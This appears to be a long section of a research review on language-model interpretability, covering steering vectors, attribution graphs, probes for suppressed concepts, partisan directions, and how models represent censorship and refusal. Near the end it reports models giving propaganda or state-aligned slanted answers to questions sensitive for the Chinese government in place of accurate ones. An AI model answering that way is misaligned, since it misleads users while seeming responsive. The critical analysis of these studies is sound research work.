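Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, worked out what determines the effect of a push. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of next words associated with it, such as "cruel" for care. The model first computes a number $z_i$ for each word in its vocabulary, called a logit, and then turns these into probabilities:

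$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A small push changes each logit by some amount $\Delta z_i$. To a first approximation, $\Delta z = J\,\alpha v$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. A word becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average, weighted by probability. Let $r_i$ be 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. Their total probability then changes by

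$$\sum_i r_i\, \Delta p_i \approx \sum_i p_i\, r_i \big(\Delta z_i - \overline{\Delta z}\big) = \text{Cov}_p(r, \Delta z)$$

Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so this equals

$$\sigma_p(\Delta z)\;\times\;\sigma_p(r)\;\times\;\text{Corr}_p(r, \Delta z)$$

with all three weighted by the probabilities $p$. The first factor, *capacity*, is how much the push changes the logits relative to one another. The second, *responsiveness*, depends on how likely the concept's words already are. It is $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$ if their total probability is $P$, so it is small when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain. The third, *alignment*, is whether the logits that rise belong to the right words.

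Suppose that a model is completing "What he did was", that "cruel" is the only word that counts as expressing care, and that "rude" has a probability of 30%.

| Effect of the push | Probability of "cruel" before | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the logit of "cruel" by 0.1 | 20% | 0.040 | 0.40 | 1 | +1.6 |
| Raises the logit of "cruel" by 0.01 | 20% | 0.004 | 0.40 | 1 | +0.16 |
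| Raises the logit of "cruel" by 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.003 | 0.03 | 1 | +0.01 |
| Raises the logit of "rude" by 0.1 | 20% | 0.046 | 0.40 | −0.33 | −0.6 |

In the last row, a direction that might well detect condemnation makes "cruel" less likely, because "rude" takes some of its probability.

Shafran and Geva tested the formula on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They classified cases as high or low on each factor and compared the effects of steering. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect.

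Capacity helps to explain why probes that detect a concept well can be poor at steering. At a typical point in a text, a model's output was sensitive to only a few dozen directions, about 1% of those available, and a probe's weights can lie largely outside them. Difference-of-means directions had 26% more capacity than linear probes, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's earlier finding that difference-of-means directions often steer better. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to high-capacity directions, the median steering score rose by between 17% (Llama) and 118% (Gemma), while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. But the restricted probes often steered no better than difference-of-means directions.

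Differences between contexts are a bigger problem for the idea that a model has one direction for each concept. For each context, Shafran and Geva computed the direction that would most promote the concept's words. In most of the models, the directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. The effect of a push also depended on where in the text they applied it. When they gave a model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", pushing along a direction for green had a 3.2 times larger effect on the final answer at the word "green" than at the end.

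A fixed loyalty direction may therefore work well on one questionnaire item and badly on another, which an average over items would hide. The questionnaire is also an unusually favourable setting, because several of the five answers probably have a reasonable probability before steering. In open-ended advice, the relevant words may start out very unlikely. The formula also counts only words that express the concept, so it would miss a case where loyalty determined the model's verdict but the model just answered "yes".

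How well steering works also depends on the text used to build the direction. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the intervention method fixed and changed only the activations used to build the direction, which substantially changed how well steering worked in three instruct models. The best activations came from points where the model was about to produce the behaviour, rather than from text that only contained it. The moral directions were built from scenarios that the models only read, so better directions may exist.

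### Steering against prompting

The obvious alternative to steering a model is asking it to behave differently. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 500 concepts in two Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A judge model gave each steered response 0, 1 or 2 points each for expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1, for example, give $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$.

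| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the probe scored less than half as high on steering. Choosing features by how well they detected a concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Prompting worked much better on the larger model, while most steering methods hardly improved.

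Later studies narrowed the gap between steering and prompting but did not clearly close it. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that poor labels had limited the autoencoders' performance. They matched features to the tags users give their posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering performed almost as well as a form of fine-tuning but still worse than prompting. They also call the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers train models to follow instructions. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt strongly affects some tokens and has almost no effect on others, whereas ordinary steering is applied to all of them. Their method learns how strongly to steer at each token by imitating prompts, and it compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

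Steering works much better for broad targets than for specific ones. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards broad traits such as autonomy, particular ways of expressing them, and exact words such as "self-authored". For broad personality traits in Gemma-2-9B, steering with the difference of means scored 3.10 out of 4, about the same as prompting, which scored 2.99 or 3.10 depending on whether the prompt included examples. For exact words, steering scored 0.05, while prompting scored more than 3. Low responsiveness would explain this, since a word like "self-authored" is very unlikely before steering. Moral foundations are broad dispositions, so they may be among the easier targets.

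The most comprehensive comparison is less favourable to steering. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma models and measured side effects on language quality, general abilities, bias, refusals and truthfulness. No steering method, including a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's, expressed the target concepts more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects. Methods that expressed a concept more strongly generally had worse side effects.

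When steering works less well than prompting, this matters less for attribution than for controlling a model, because a prompt can make a model talk about loyalty without identifying a direction inside the model that has this effect. Side effects matter for both purposes, because they suggest that steering changed more than the intended concept. The 14-model study checked only general knowledge for side effects, and its researchers acknowledge that they didn't comprehensively measure changes in refusals, bias or toxicity. If a loyalty direction also made a model more agreeable, researchers could not separate the two effects using the questionnaire alone.

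## Tracing how a concept is computed, apart from what the model says

Steering shows the effect of changing a concept's strength, but not how the model computed that strength. Attribution graphs help trace that computation by mapping the features that were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to later features. Researchers usually build these graphs backwards from the next word, but Palit and colleagues started from a probe's score so they could study concepts the model never mentions.

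### Attribution graphs

Attribution is difficult because the nonlinear steps in MLP blocks and attention heads prevent a model's results from being simple sums of contributions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLP blocks. Each transcoder feature reads the activation at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. A concept that persists through ten layers can therefore be one feature instead of ten near-copies.

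When the researchers replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with transcoders, its most likely next word stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they therefore add a correction at each layer for the transcoder's error, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original exactly, and the direct links between features are linear.

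The direct contribution of a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} \big(d_s^{(\ell)}\big)^{\top} J_\ell\, g_t$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the earlier feature, $d_s^{(\ell)}$ is the direction it adds at layer $\ell$, and $g_t$ is the list of encoder weights of the later feature. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry the addition to the layer and token where $t$ reads it. Adding up everything that reaches $t$ gives its encoder score. The researchers repeat this for each contributor until they get back to the words of the prompt, then prune the graph. This typically removes about nine in ten features and loses about 20% of the explanation.

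In one example, a model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to features that promote "DAG". When the researchers reversed the features for one of the words, the features for its letter weakened, as expected from the graph.

Such checks are necessary because the graph describes the imitation, which may reach the same output differently from the real model. Across many pairs of features, how strongly one feature influenced a later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. Predictions were much worse for effects many layers later. The corrections are also unexplained. In one graph, about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt, and the rest came from corrections.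 *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a similar average, 61.7%, for the best of four transcoder designs.

Freezing attention also means the graphs don't explain the attention weights. When a model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that it copied the letter from the option with 1945, but not how it selected that option, because the selection happened in the attention weights. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover these weights.

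### Making a probe score the target

A probe's score is also a dot product with an activation, $S = \theta \cdot h$, so it can take the place of the later feature. Palit and colleagues replace the encoder weights $g_t$ with the probe direction $\theta$:

$$A_{s \to \text{probe}} = a_s \sum_{\ell} \big(d_s^{(\ell)}\big)^{\top} J_\ell\, \theta$$

Concept-Targeted Attribution traces a concept instead of the next word. The rest of the procedure is unchanged, so researchers can build two graphs for the same prompt, one for the concept and one for the next word.

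Take the harassment report with the toxic quotation again, where the next word may be "removed". Suppose that activations have two numbers, the toxicity direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the logit of "removed" is the dot product of the final activation with $(0.4, -0.8)$. Three invented features contribute:

| Feature | Strength | Share carried to the last token | Direction | Adds to toxicity score | Adds to "removed" |
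|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 3 | 0.4 | (1, 0.5) | 1.2 | 0 |
| Formal report | 2 | 0.5 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Rule-breaking | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A graph built from the output word "removed" would leave out the insult feature, even though that feature supplies two thirds of the toxicity score. A graph built from the toxicity score would include the insult feature but leave out the feature for formal reports. Both graphs would include the rule-breaking feature.

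Frozen attention can also hide the insult's influence. If an attention head focused on the word "report" because the quotation was toxic, the insult would have influenced the choice of "removed" without appearing in the graph for that choice.

The researchers tested toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They traced each concept from the layer where its average score rose most steeply, because later layers may only carry it forward. In Gemma, this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness.

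### Removing features from each graph

For each prompt, Palit and colleagues divided the features into those found only in the probe's graph, those found only in the next word's graph, and those found in both. They removed one group at a time, using 50 prompts per concept. The table shows the probe score after each removal and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which the most likely next word changed.

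| Model and concept | Original score | Without probe-only features | Without output-only features | Without shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Gemma, sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Gemma, reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |
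| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Llama, sentiment | −0.47 | 2.40 (0%) | −0.48 (100%) | 0.45 (25%) |
| Llama, reasoning | 0.60 | 0.39 (0%) | 0.57 (100%) | −0.33 (58%) |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

In most rows, removing the features specific to either the probe or the output changed that target and had little effect on the other. Palit and colleagues conclude that knowing and saying depend on distinct, causally separable circuits.

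### Whether knowing and saying are separate

The researchers selected the probe-only features for their contribution to the score and the output-only features for their contribution to the next word, so each group should affect its own target. The argument therefore depends on the finding that neither group affected the other's target.

Even these results are weaker evidence than they look. The probe-only group excludes every feature that was important in the other graph, so removing it should have little effect on the next word. The test is also coarse, because a word that fell from 90% to 50% probability would usually still be the most likely one. When the output-only features are removed, the toxicity score may stay stable partly because some of them are in layers after the one where it is read. A feature in layer 24, for example, can change the next word but not a toxicity score read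 at layer 22. Listing the output-only features by layer would show how much this matters. Removing the same number of random active features, as Tiwari and colleagues did for truth, would be another useful control.

The shared features are the main reason to doubt that the circuits are cleanly separate. Gemma's toxicity graphs had about 190 probe-only features and 166 shared ones. Removing the shared features changed the next word on 38% of prompts and lowered the score by 66.0, slightly more than the 61.2 from removing the probe-only features. Nearly half of the toxicity graph therefore also contributes to the output, so "partly separate" is a better description than the paper's "causally non-overlapping circuits".

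Truthfulness is hard to separate from the computation of the model's next word. Removing the probe-only features for truthfulness changed Gemma's next word in a quarter of cases, and removing the shared features eliminated 93% of the probe's score. In Llama there was little to separate. The truthfulness probe was right only 55.2% of the time, its graphs had about 11 probe-only features, and removing them left the score unchanged.

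Other results from Llama are hard to interpret. Removing the probe-only features for sentiment moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40. The new score has the opposite sign and is about five times as large in magnitude, although the paper describes the change as a reduction in magnitude. Removing the shared toxicity features raised the toxicity score.

Palit and colleagues also report that their four concept directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of at most 0.069. They call this a property of the model, but it results from their use of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes directions perpendicular by subtracting from each one whatever it has in common with the earlier ones. For example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Subtracting $0.6 \times (1, 0)$ from the second leaves $(0, 0.8)$, which is perpendicular to the first. The cosines also don't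 describe the directions that the researchers traced, because according to the paper's appendix, the graphs used the differences of means without orthogonalisation.

Both models are also very small by current standards, partly because cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train. A larger model might separate concepts from output either more cleanly or less cleanly.

### What the traced features respond to

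The graphs may be more useful for finding out what a probe detects. Palit and colleagues trained the toxicity probe on pairs of toxic sentences and polite rewrites. They argue that because both sentences in a pair have the same topic, the probe must isolate harmful intent. But rewriting a sentence politely removes any slurs and swear words, so the probe could succeed by detecting those words.

The features suggest that it does, since two from the first layer carried most of the signal, one for insults about people's intelligence and one for expletives and slurs. When either was active, the predicted score shifted by more than 17 points. Such a probe would presumably give the harassment report a high score because of the words it quotes, whether the report endorsed or condemned them.

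The other probes also picked up properties of their datasets. One feature appeared in the graphs for 71 reasoning prompts and in none of those for simple recall. It responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it probably detects how the reasoning questions are phrased. A feature that the researchers call a falsehood detector responds to place names, which occur in both the true statement "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" and the false version with Osaka.

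Some feature labels are doubtful. The feature labeled "expletives and slurs" was also active in 87 of 100 film-review prompts, about equally on positive and negative ones, so the label can't be a full description.

Such features may also belong to the transcoder rather than the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 public transcoders and found that many features closely match single neurons. The remaining features varied more between training runs and didn't match how the real MLP block responds to small changes in its input. Neuron-like features made up over half of the activity in late layers but much less in early ones. If this also holds for the transcoders Palit and colleagues used, the first-layer toxicity features are among those that most need independent checking.

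### Predicting a probe's accuracy from its graph

Palit and colleagues then tested whether the shape of a graph predicts how accurately a probe can decode a concept at a given layer. They described each graph with 35 numbers, such as how densely its features were connected, and averaged these over 100 prompts for each concept and layer. They used a regression model built from small decision trees to predict the probe's accuracy from these averages. In Gemma, predicted and actual accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a prediction based only on the layer. At layers where probes were accurate, a few strong features tended to dominate the graph.

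The test was easier than it sounds. The researchers kept each combination of concept and layer in either the training or the test data, but a concept's layer 15 could be in one and its layer 16 in the other. From the middle of the network on, graphs from neighbouring layers shared about 90% of their features, and a probe's accuracy usually changes little from one layer to the next. The regression could therefore do well by matching a test graph to a similar training graph from a neighbouring layer.

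Leaving out a whole concept prevents this. The rank correlation was still 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning in Gemma, but in Llama it ranged from −0.74 to 0.48. For differences between layers within a concept, the correlation in Llama was 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero.

Each graph starts from a probe direction that the researchers derived from labelled examples. The graphs therefore aren't probe-free, although the paper suggests that their shape could work as a "probe-free indicator" of how well a model has learned a concept.

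### Concepts a model is told not to mention

A model may also avoid mentioning a concept because the prompt forbids it. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, compared prompts that asked for a concept, banned it or didn't mention it. They might ask a model to describe an arctic environment and add "Do not mention white bear". They used 17 concepts, including weapons, self-harm and politics, and trained probes to detect each one.

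Banned concepts remained easy to decode. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average probe score at the tokens associated with the concept was 0.85 when the prompt banned it, 0.87 when the prompt asked for it, and 0.26 when the prompt left it out. Some prompts banned a description, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", without naming the concept. Scores for these prompts fell between those for the other two conditions in all three models tested, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters.

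This doesn't establish that the model kept the concept active while it wrote. The researchers averaged activations over token positions that seem to include the prompt. If a probe detects "white bear" in an instruction about white bears, that shows only that the model has processed the instruction. The indirect bans have the same problem, because a good description of a concept also activates it.

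Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this by measuring activations only on the tokens that a model wrote. Lindsey asked Claude models to write an unrelated sentence while either thinking or not thinking about a word such as "aquariums". The activations were more similar to the word's direction when the models were told to think about it, but in most of the models the similarity was above the baseline for unrelated words even when they were told not to. In Claude Opus 4.1, the similarity returned to the baseline by the last layer, so the word had almost no effect on the output, whereas in the older Claude 3 models it stayed higher.

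Both instructions name the word, so naming it can't alone explain the difference between them. The difference was much smaller or absent between sentences such as "I don't often think about aquariums" and their positive versions. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found a similar difference in a model that processes images. While the model wrote a fixed caption, "imagine" produced a stronger representation than "do not think about" for 95 to 99% of concepts in layers 37 to 61.

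It is less clear whether a banned concept influences what the model writes. Ramnauth and Scassellati report that it does, because the model's texts were slightly closer in meaning to the concept when the prompt banned it (similarity 0.285) than when the prompt left it out (0.273). But the similarity was even higher (0.297) when the prompt banned something unrelated, such as flowers, so the small increase may come from having any ban in the prompt.

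They also report that the models never named a banned concept, but they excluded outputs that did from the analysis. For direct bans, 375 of 408 outputs remained. If the missing 33 named the concept, the real rate was about 8%, not far below the 10% for prompts that didn't mention it.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that telling a model not to mention a word can make it more likely to say that word. In most of the nine open models they tested, the banned word was more likely soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of other text. This could be because the model had just read the word, so a prompt that names the word without banning it would be a better comparison. They also switched off attention heads one at a time and found that 15 to 20 heads, mostly in the middle layers, typically accounted for at least 80% of the effect. This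 is causal evidence that particular heads make the banned word more likely, but it doesn't show that they do so because of the ban.

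## Political and safety-policy concepts compared across models

Training can also make a model avoid saying something that the prompt doesn't forbid. For example, post-training teaches models to give balanced answers about abortion and to decline to help build a bomb. Such training could remove a concept from the model's activations, or leave it there and change only how the model responds. To find out which, researchers compare the base and instruct versions of one model, or several models that answer the same questions differently.

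### Party in politicians' tweets

For *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam used 190,491 tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. When Tam asked the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B for the party of each tweet's author, it was right 64.4% of the time. Logistic regression probes on its activations did much better. Their AUROC rose from 0.53 at the start of the network to 0.92 by layer 14 and was 0.935 at layer 18, which Tam used for the later experiments.

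Tweets without partisan content, such as one senator's yearly "Happy Festivus", lower both the model's accuracy and the probe's AUROC. Tam argues that they lower only the accuracy, and that this explains part of the gap between the two figures. Suppose the model was right about every partisan tweet and guessed on the rest. An accuracy of 64.4% would then mean that 71% of the tweets had no partisan content. In about half of all pairs of a Republican and a Democratic tweet, neither tweet would have any, so no probe could reach an AUROC above about 0.75. The probe's AUROC is higher than that, so the activations contain information about party that the model's answers don't reflect.

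Some of the gap may still arise because the probe learned from labelled tweets while the model saw no examples. If tweets by the same politician were in both the training and test sets, the probe could also have learned to recognise some politicians by their style.

The difference of means had an AUROC of only 0.715 at layer 18, and Tam takes this as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions. But a shift along a single direction could produce the same gap. In the earlier two-number example, LDA beat the difference of means by cancelling correlated noise.

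Tam then steered the model on 150 prompts about contested issues, pushing its activations left or right by 15 to 30% of their length. When completing "Medicare for All would", the model praised universal coverage after a leftward push and called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a rightward one. The model also attributed statements to real politicians and commentators that Tam could not trace to them.

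Pushing the model left or right didn't always move its answers the expected way. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, the rightward push produced an argument that this would be constitutional, and the leftward push produced a warning against it. Removing the direction didn't reliably make the model neutral either. With the direction removed, the model called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care". Tam did not try random directions of the same length, which would have shown how much of the change came just from disturbing the model.

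Tam concludes that the model adapts its answers to a user's inferred politics. The experiments don't test this, because Tam never gave the model any information about a user.

### Five partisan features

To break the partisan direction into parts, Tam trained a TopK autoencoder with 32,768 features on the layer-18 activations from the tweets. A probe that used only these features had an AUROC of 0.911, so they capture most of the partisan signal. For each of the features with the largest weights, Tam then read the 30 tweets that activated it most strongly. Five of these features had a recognisable political theme.

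| Theme | Party of the top 30 tweets |
|---|---|
| Attacks on Joe Biden | 30 Republican |
| Republican opposition | 30 Republican |
| Crime and inflation | 29 Republican |
| Progressive legislation | 30 Democratic |
| Social justice, abortion and guns | 28 Democratic |

The second study, *The Neutral Mask*, calls these policy features. But attacking Joe Biden isn't a policy position, and politicians' tweets reveal their party through slogans and whom they attack as well as through policies. The labels also depend on Tam's own reading of the tweets. For example, the first study describes the feature for progressive legislation as one for voting rights and democracy.

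### One model before and after post-training

Tam gave the base and instruct versions of the model 84 unfinished sentences, some political and some about things like cooking a steak. Tam scored each one along the partisan direction at layer 18, where positive scores mean Republican and negative ones Democratic.

| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.50 | −0.01 |
| Highest score | 1.25 | 0.39 |
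| Range | 1.75 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Different features active | 706 | 244 |

The two models also answered differently. The base model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the voice of that conservative think tank, and wrote about the American Civil Liberties Union as "we". The instruct model described both organisations from the outside and listed arguments on both sides of contested issues. The five political features were sometimes active in the base model, but their activation was zero in the instruct model for all 84 prompts. Tam concludes that training hides partisan structure without removing it.

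We can't conclude from the scores that a partisan direction survived training, because Tam fitted the probe only on the instruct model. As Tam acknowledges, the base model's scores therefore have no clear partisan meaning. In the base model, the Heritage Foundation prompt scored more than ten standard deviations above the average Republican tweet, so that model's activations lie far outside the range on which Tam fitted the probe. To show that the direction survived, one would first have to find it in the base model with a probe trained on that model.

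Even in the instruct model, the score is a poor measure of partisanship outside the tweets. The model's balanced answers averaged 0.169, higher than the 0.080 average for Republican tweets. Tam traces most of this offset to a constant in the autoencoder, and much of the rest to a feature for numbered lists and formal writing, a style that was more common in Republican tweets. This explanation for the feature is plausible, but it means a change in writing style can look like a change in politics.

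The five features' inactivity in the instruct model is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Tam found them in that model's own activations, so they do activate on partisan tweets, even though they didn't on these 84 prompts. They weren't very active in the base model either. Tam describes seven cases out of a possible 420 (five features times 84 prompts), and three of the seven involved prompts about breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car.

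Prompt format may explain much of the difference between the two versions of the model. In *The Neutral Mask*, the instruct model didn't continue "Medicare for All would" but started again with "Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform". In the first study, the same model continued the sentence. This suggests that Tam used a chat format in *The Neutral Mask* and plain text in the first study. A chat prompt ends with the same formatting tokens regardless of the question. If Tam took the activation at the last of these tokens, the scores would be close together and the same features would keep recurring, even if training had not affected partisanship. The paper doesn't specify the format or the token. Running both versions of the model in both formats would show whether the format explains the difference.

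Tam also steered both versions along single features, using 12 prompts. Steering along the anti-Biden feature made the base model call diversity programmes "a joke", while the instruct model still gave a neutral description. In Tam's view, training "severs the causal pathway" from partisan features to text. The published examples of the progressive feature provide little further evidence for this, because the base model already defended diversity programmes and abortion rights without steering. The pathway can't be completely severed, since the instruct model's answers did change when Tam steered it along the whole partisan direction in the first study. Training may have weakened it, at least for some features and in some formats.

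These findings all come from a single pair of models. Post-training affected moral directions differently across model families, so its effect on partisan directions could vary too.

### Lawmakers' voting records

Roll-call votes reflect policy positions more directly than tweets do. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) used scores that political scientists compute from these votes, ranging from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They prompted three chat models to write a statement as each of 552 politicians, nearly all members of the 2019–2021 Congress. They then trained a separate linear probe on each attention head's output to predict the politician's score.

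The predictions of the best heads had a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.86 with the scores of held-out politicians. Nonlinear probes did about equally well. With shuffled scores the correlation was still about 0.15, probably because this was also the best result among many heads.

Party accounts for much of the 0.85. Suppose there are two equally large parties, and every Republican is more conservative than every Democrat. A probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each party at random would already have a rank correlation of 0.75. If it also had a rank correlation of $r$ within each party, the overall figure would be

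$$0.75 + 0.25\,r$$

A result of 0.85 therefore requires an $r$ of only about 0.4. The activations probably contain some information about which members of a party are moderate, but far less than the overall figure suggests.

The probes might also rely on what the models have stored about well-known names, since the prompts contained little else. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes to prompts about 400 news outlets. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with analysts' ratings of the outlets' political slant. Because the probes were not trained on news outlets, they must detect something more general than lawmakers' voting scores. They could still be detecting reputation, because Fox News's slant is as well known as a senator's.

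Steering along the probe directions shifted the slant of essays on all nine issues tested, most reliably on immigration and abortion. The correlation between steering strength and essay slant was 0.61 in Llama and about 0.4 in the other two models. These correlations are low enough that many individual essays could have shifted in the wrong direction, as some did in Tam's experiments.

Someone who wants both low taxes and legal abortion has no clear place on a single line from liberal to conservative. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues argue that such a line can confuse distinct concepts. They use pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements to learn directions for several political dimensions.

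These probes test how a model represents politicians and news outlets, not the model's own positions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested those positions more directly by asking 42 models to act as members of the House of Representatives and vote yes, no or abstain on 1,221 bills and resolutions. The models' votes spanned nearly the whole distance between the two parties. Tam suggests that forced-choice formats like this one produce political leanings that disappear when a model can present both sides.

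### Sensitive topics and different answers

Political censorship involves both senses of "policy", because the questions are about public affairs and the model's training determines whether and how it answers. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank asked four models questions in Chinese on topics sensitive for the Chinese government, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. People classified 32 answers from each model, and an answer could belong to more than one category.

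| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 93.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 94.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 99.0% |

The last column shows how well a probe distinguished sensitive questions from matched controls on a topic left out of its training. Frank needed this test because probes trained on shuffled labels fail only on held-out questions. Training accuracy was 100% even for distinguishing food from technology.

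Frank concludes that all four models detect political sensitivity but differ in a learned "routing" from detection to response. There is good evidence that probe accuracy doesn't predict a model's answers, but it is less clear that the models detect the same thing equally well. Frank chose the best layer for each model after seeing the results. When probe accuracy was averaged over a range of layers fixed in advance, it fell to 78.8% for GLM and 83.3% for Phi, and by less than 6 points for the other two. GLM and Phi are also the two models that produced little or no propaganda, so training a model to give the official line may make the concept easier to decode. The test sets were also tiny. Those for Hong Kong and COVID each had one sensitive question and one control.

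A more basic problem is that all the sensitive questions were about China and the controls were not. A probe that detected only whether a question was about China would pass the held-out test, since every held-out topic is also about China. This would explain why the concept is so easy to decode in Phi, an American model that presumably had no training in Chinese censorship. Harmless questions about Chinese food or geography would be better controls.

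Some models also answered differently depending on the language. GLM-Z1-9B, a related model, answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused about a fifth of those in Chinese. The probe prompts seem to have been in English, so it is unclear whether sensitivity can be decoded equally well in Chinese.

Frank also compared the political-sensitivity direction with a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. In four of five models, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of at most 0.07 in most layers. In GLM-4-9B, the similarity reached 0.93 with one set of political questions but only 0.16 at the same layer with a broader set. The similarity also depended on the number of examples. For Yi-1.5-9B, it was 0.83 with eight pairs of harmful and harmless requests and 0.06 with 120 pairs. Whether a model appears to handle censorship and safety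 together or separately can therefore depend on which prompts are used and how many.

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) has since localised components that help turn detection into refusal in three models. Frank also notes that the four models in the table have only decodable sensitivity in common, and do not share a direction.

### From refusals to slanted answers

Frank found that the newest models in Alibaba's Qwen family refused fewer sensitive questions than earlier ones but gave more slanted answers. Of 16 such questions in Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B refused one and Qwen3-8B refused four, while two Qwen3.5 models from 2026 refused none. Over the same period, the average slant rose from 4.33 to 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. An audit that counted only refusals would therefore have rated the newest models as the least restricted.

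Sixteen questions are too few to establish a trend, as Frank's screening of other models shows. With 8 questions, Kimi K2 seemed to censor questions about China 88 percentage points more often than matched questions about other countries. With 32 questions, the gap was 9 points. The slant ratings came from a Gemini model, which tended to rate answers as politically evasive when people didn't. In a related task, it labelled 43 answers evasive, and a human rater agreed on 14.

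A newer study gives clearer evidence that slanted answers are rising than that refusals are falling. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested four generations of Qwen models that can process images. The rate of answers with state-aligned framing rose with every generation, by a factor of five to seven overall, depending on the judge model. Refusals fell across the first three generations and rose in the fourth.

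### Harmfulness and refusal

A model that refuses a request may represent the request as harmful, or it may only be reacting to features that often came with refusals in training. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two possibilities by comparing the activation at the last token of the user's instruction with the activation at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens.

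The informative cases were the models' mistakes, which were harmful requests they answered and harmless ones they refused. At the last token of the instruction, an answered harmful request tended to lie near other harmful requests. At the last token of the prompt, it lay nearer to the harmless requests that the model had answered. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. So the instruction's last token mostly reflected harmfulness, while the prompt's last token mostly reflected what the model was about to do. It therefore matters which token Tam used, because two tokens of the same prompt can give different concepts.

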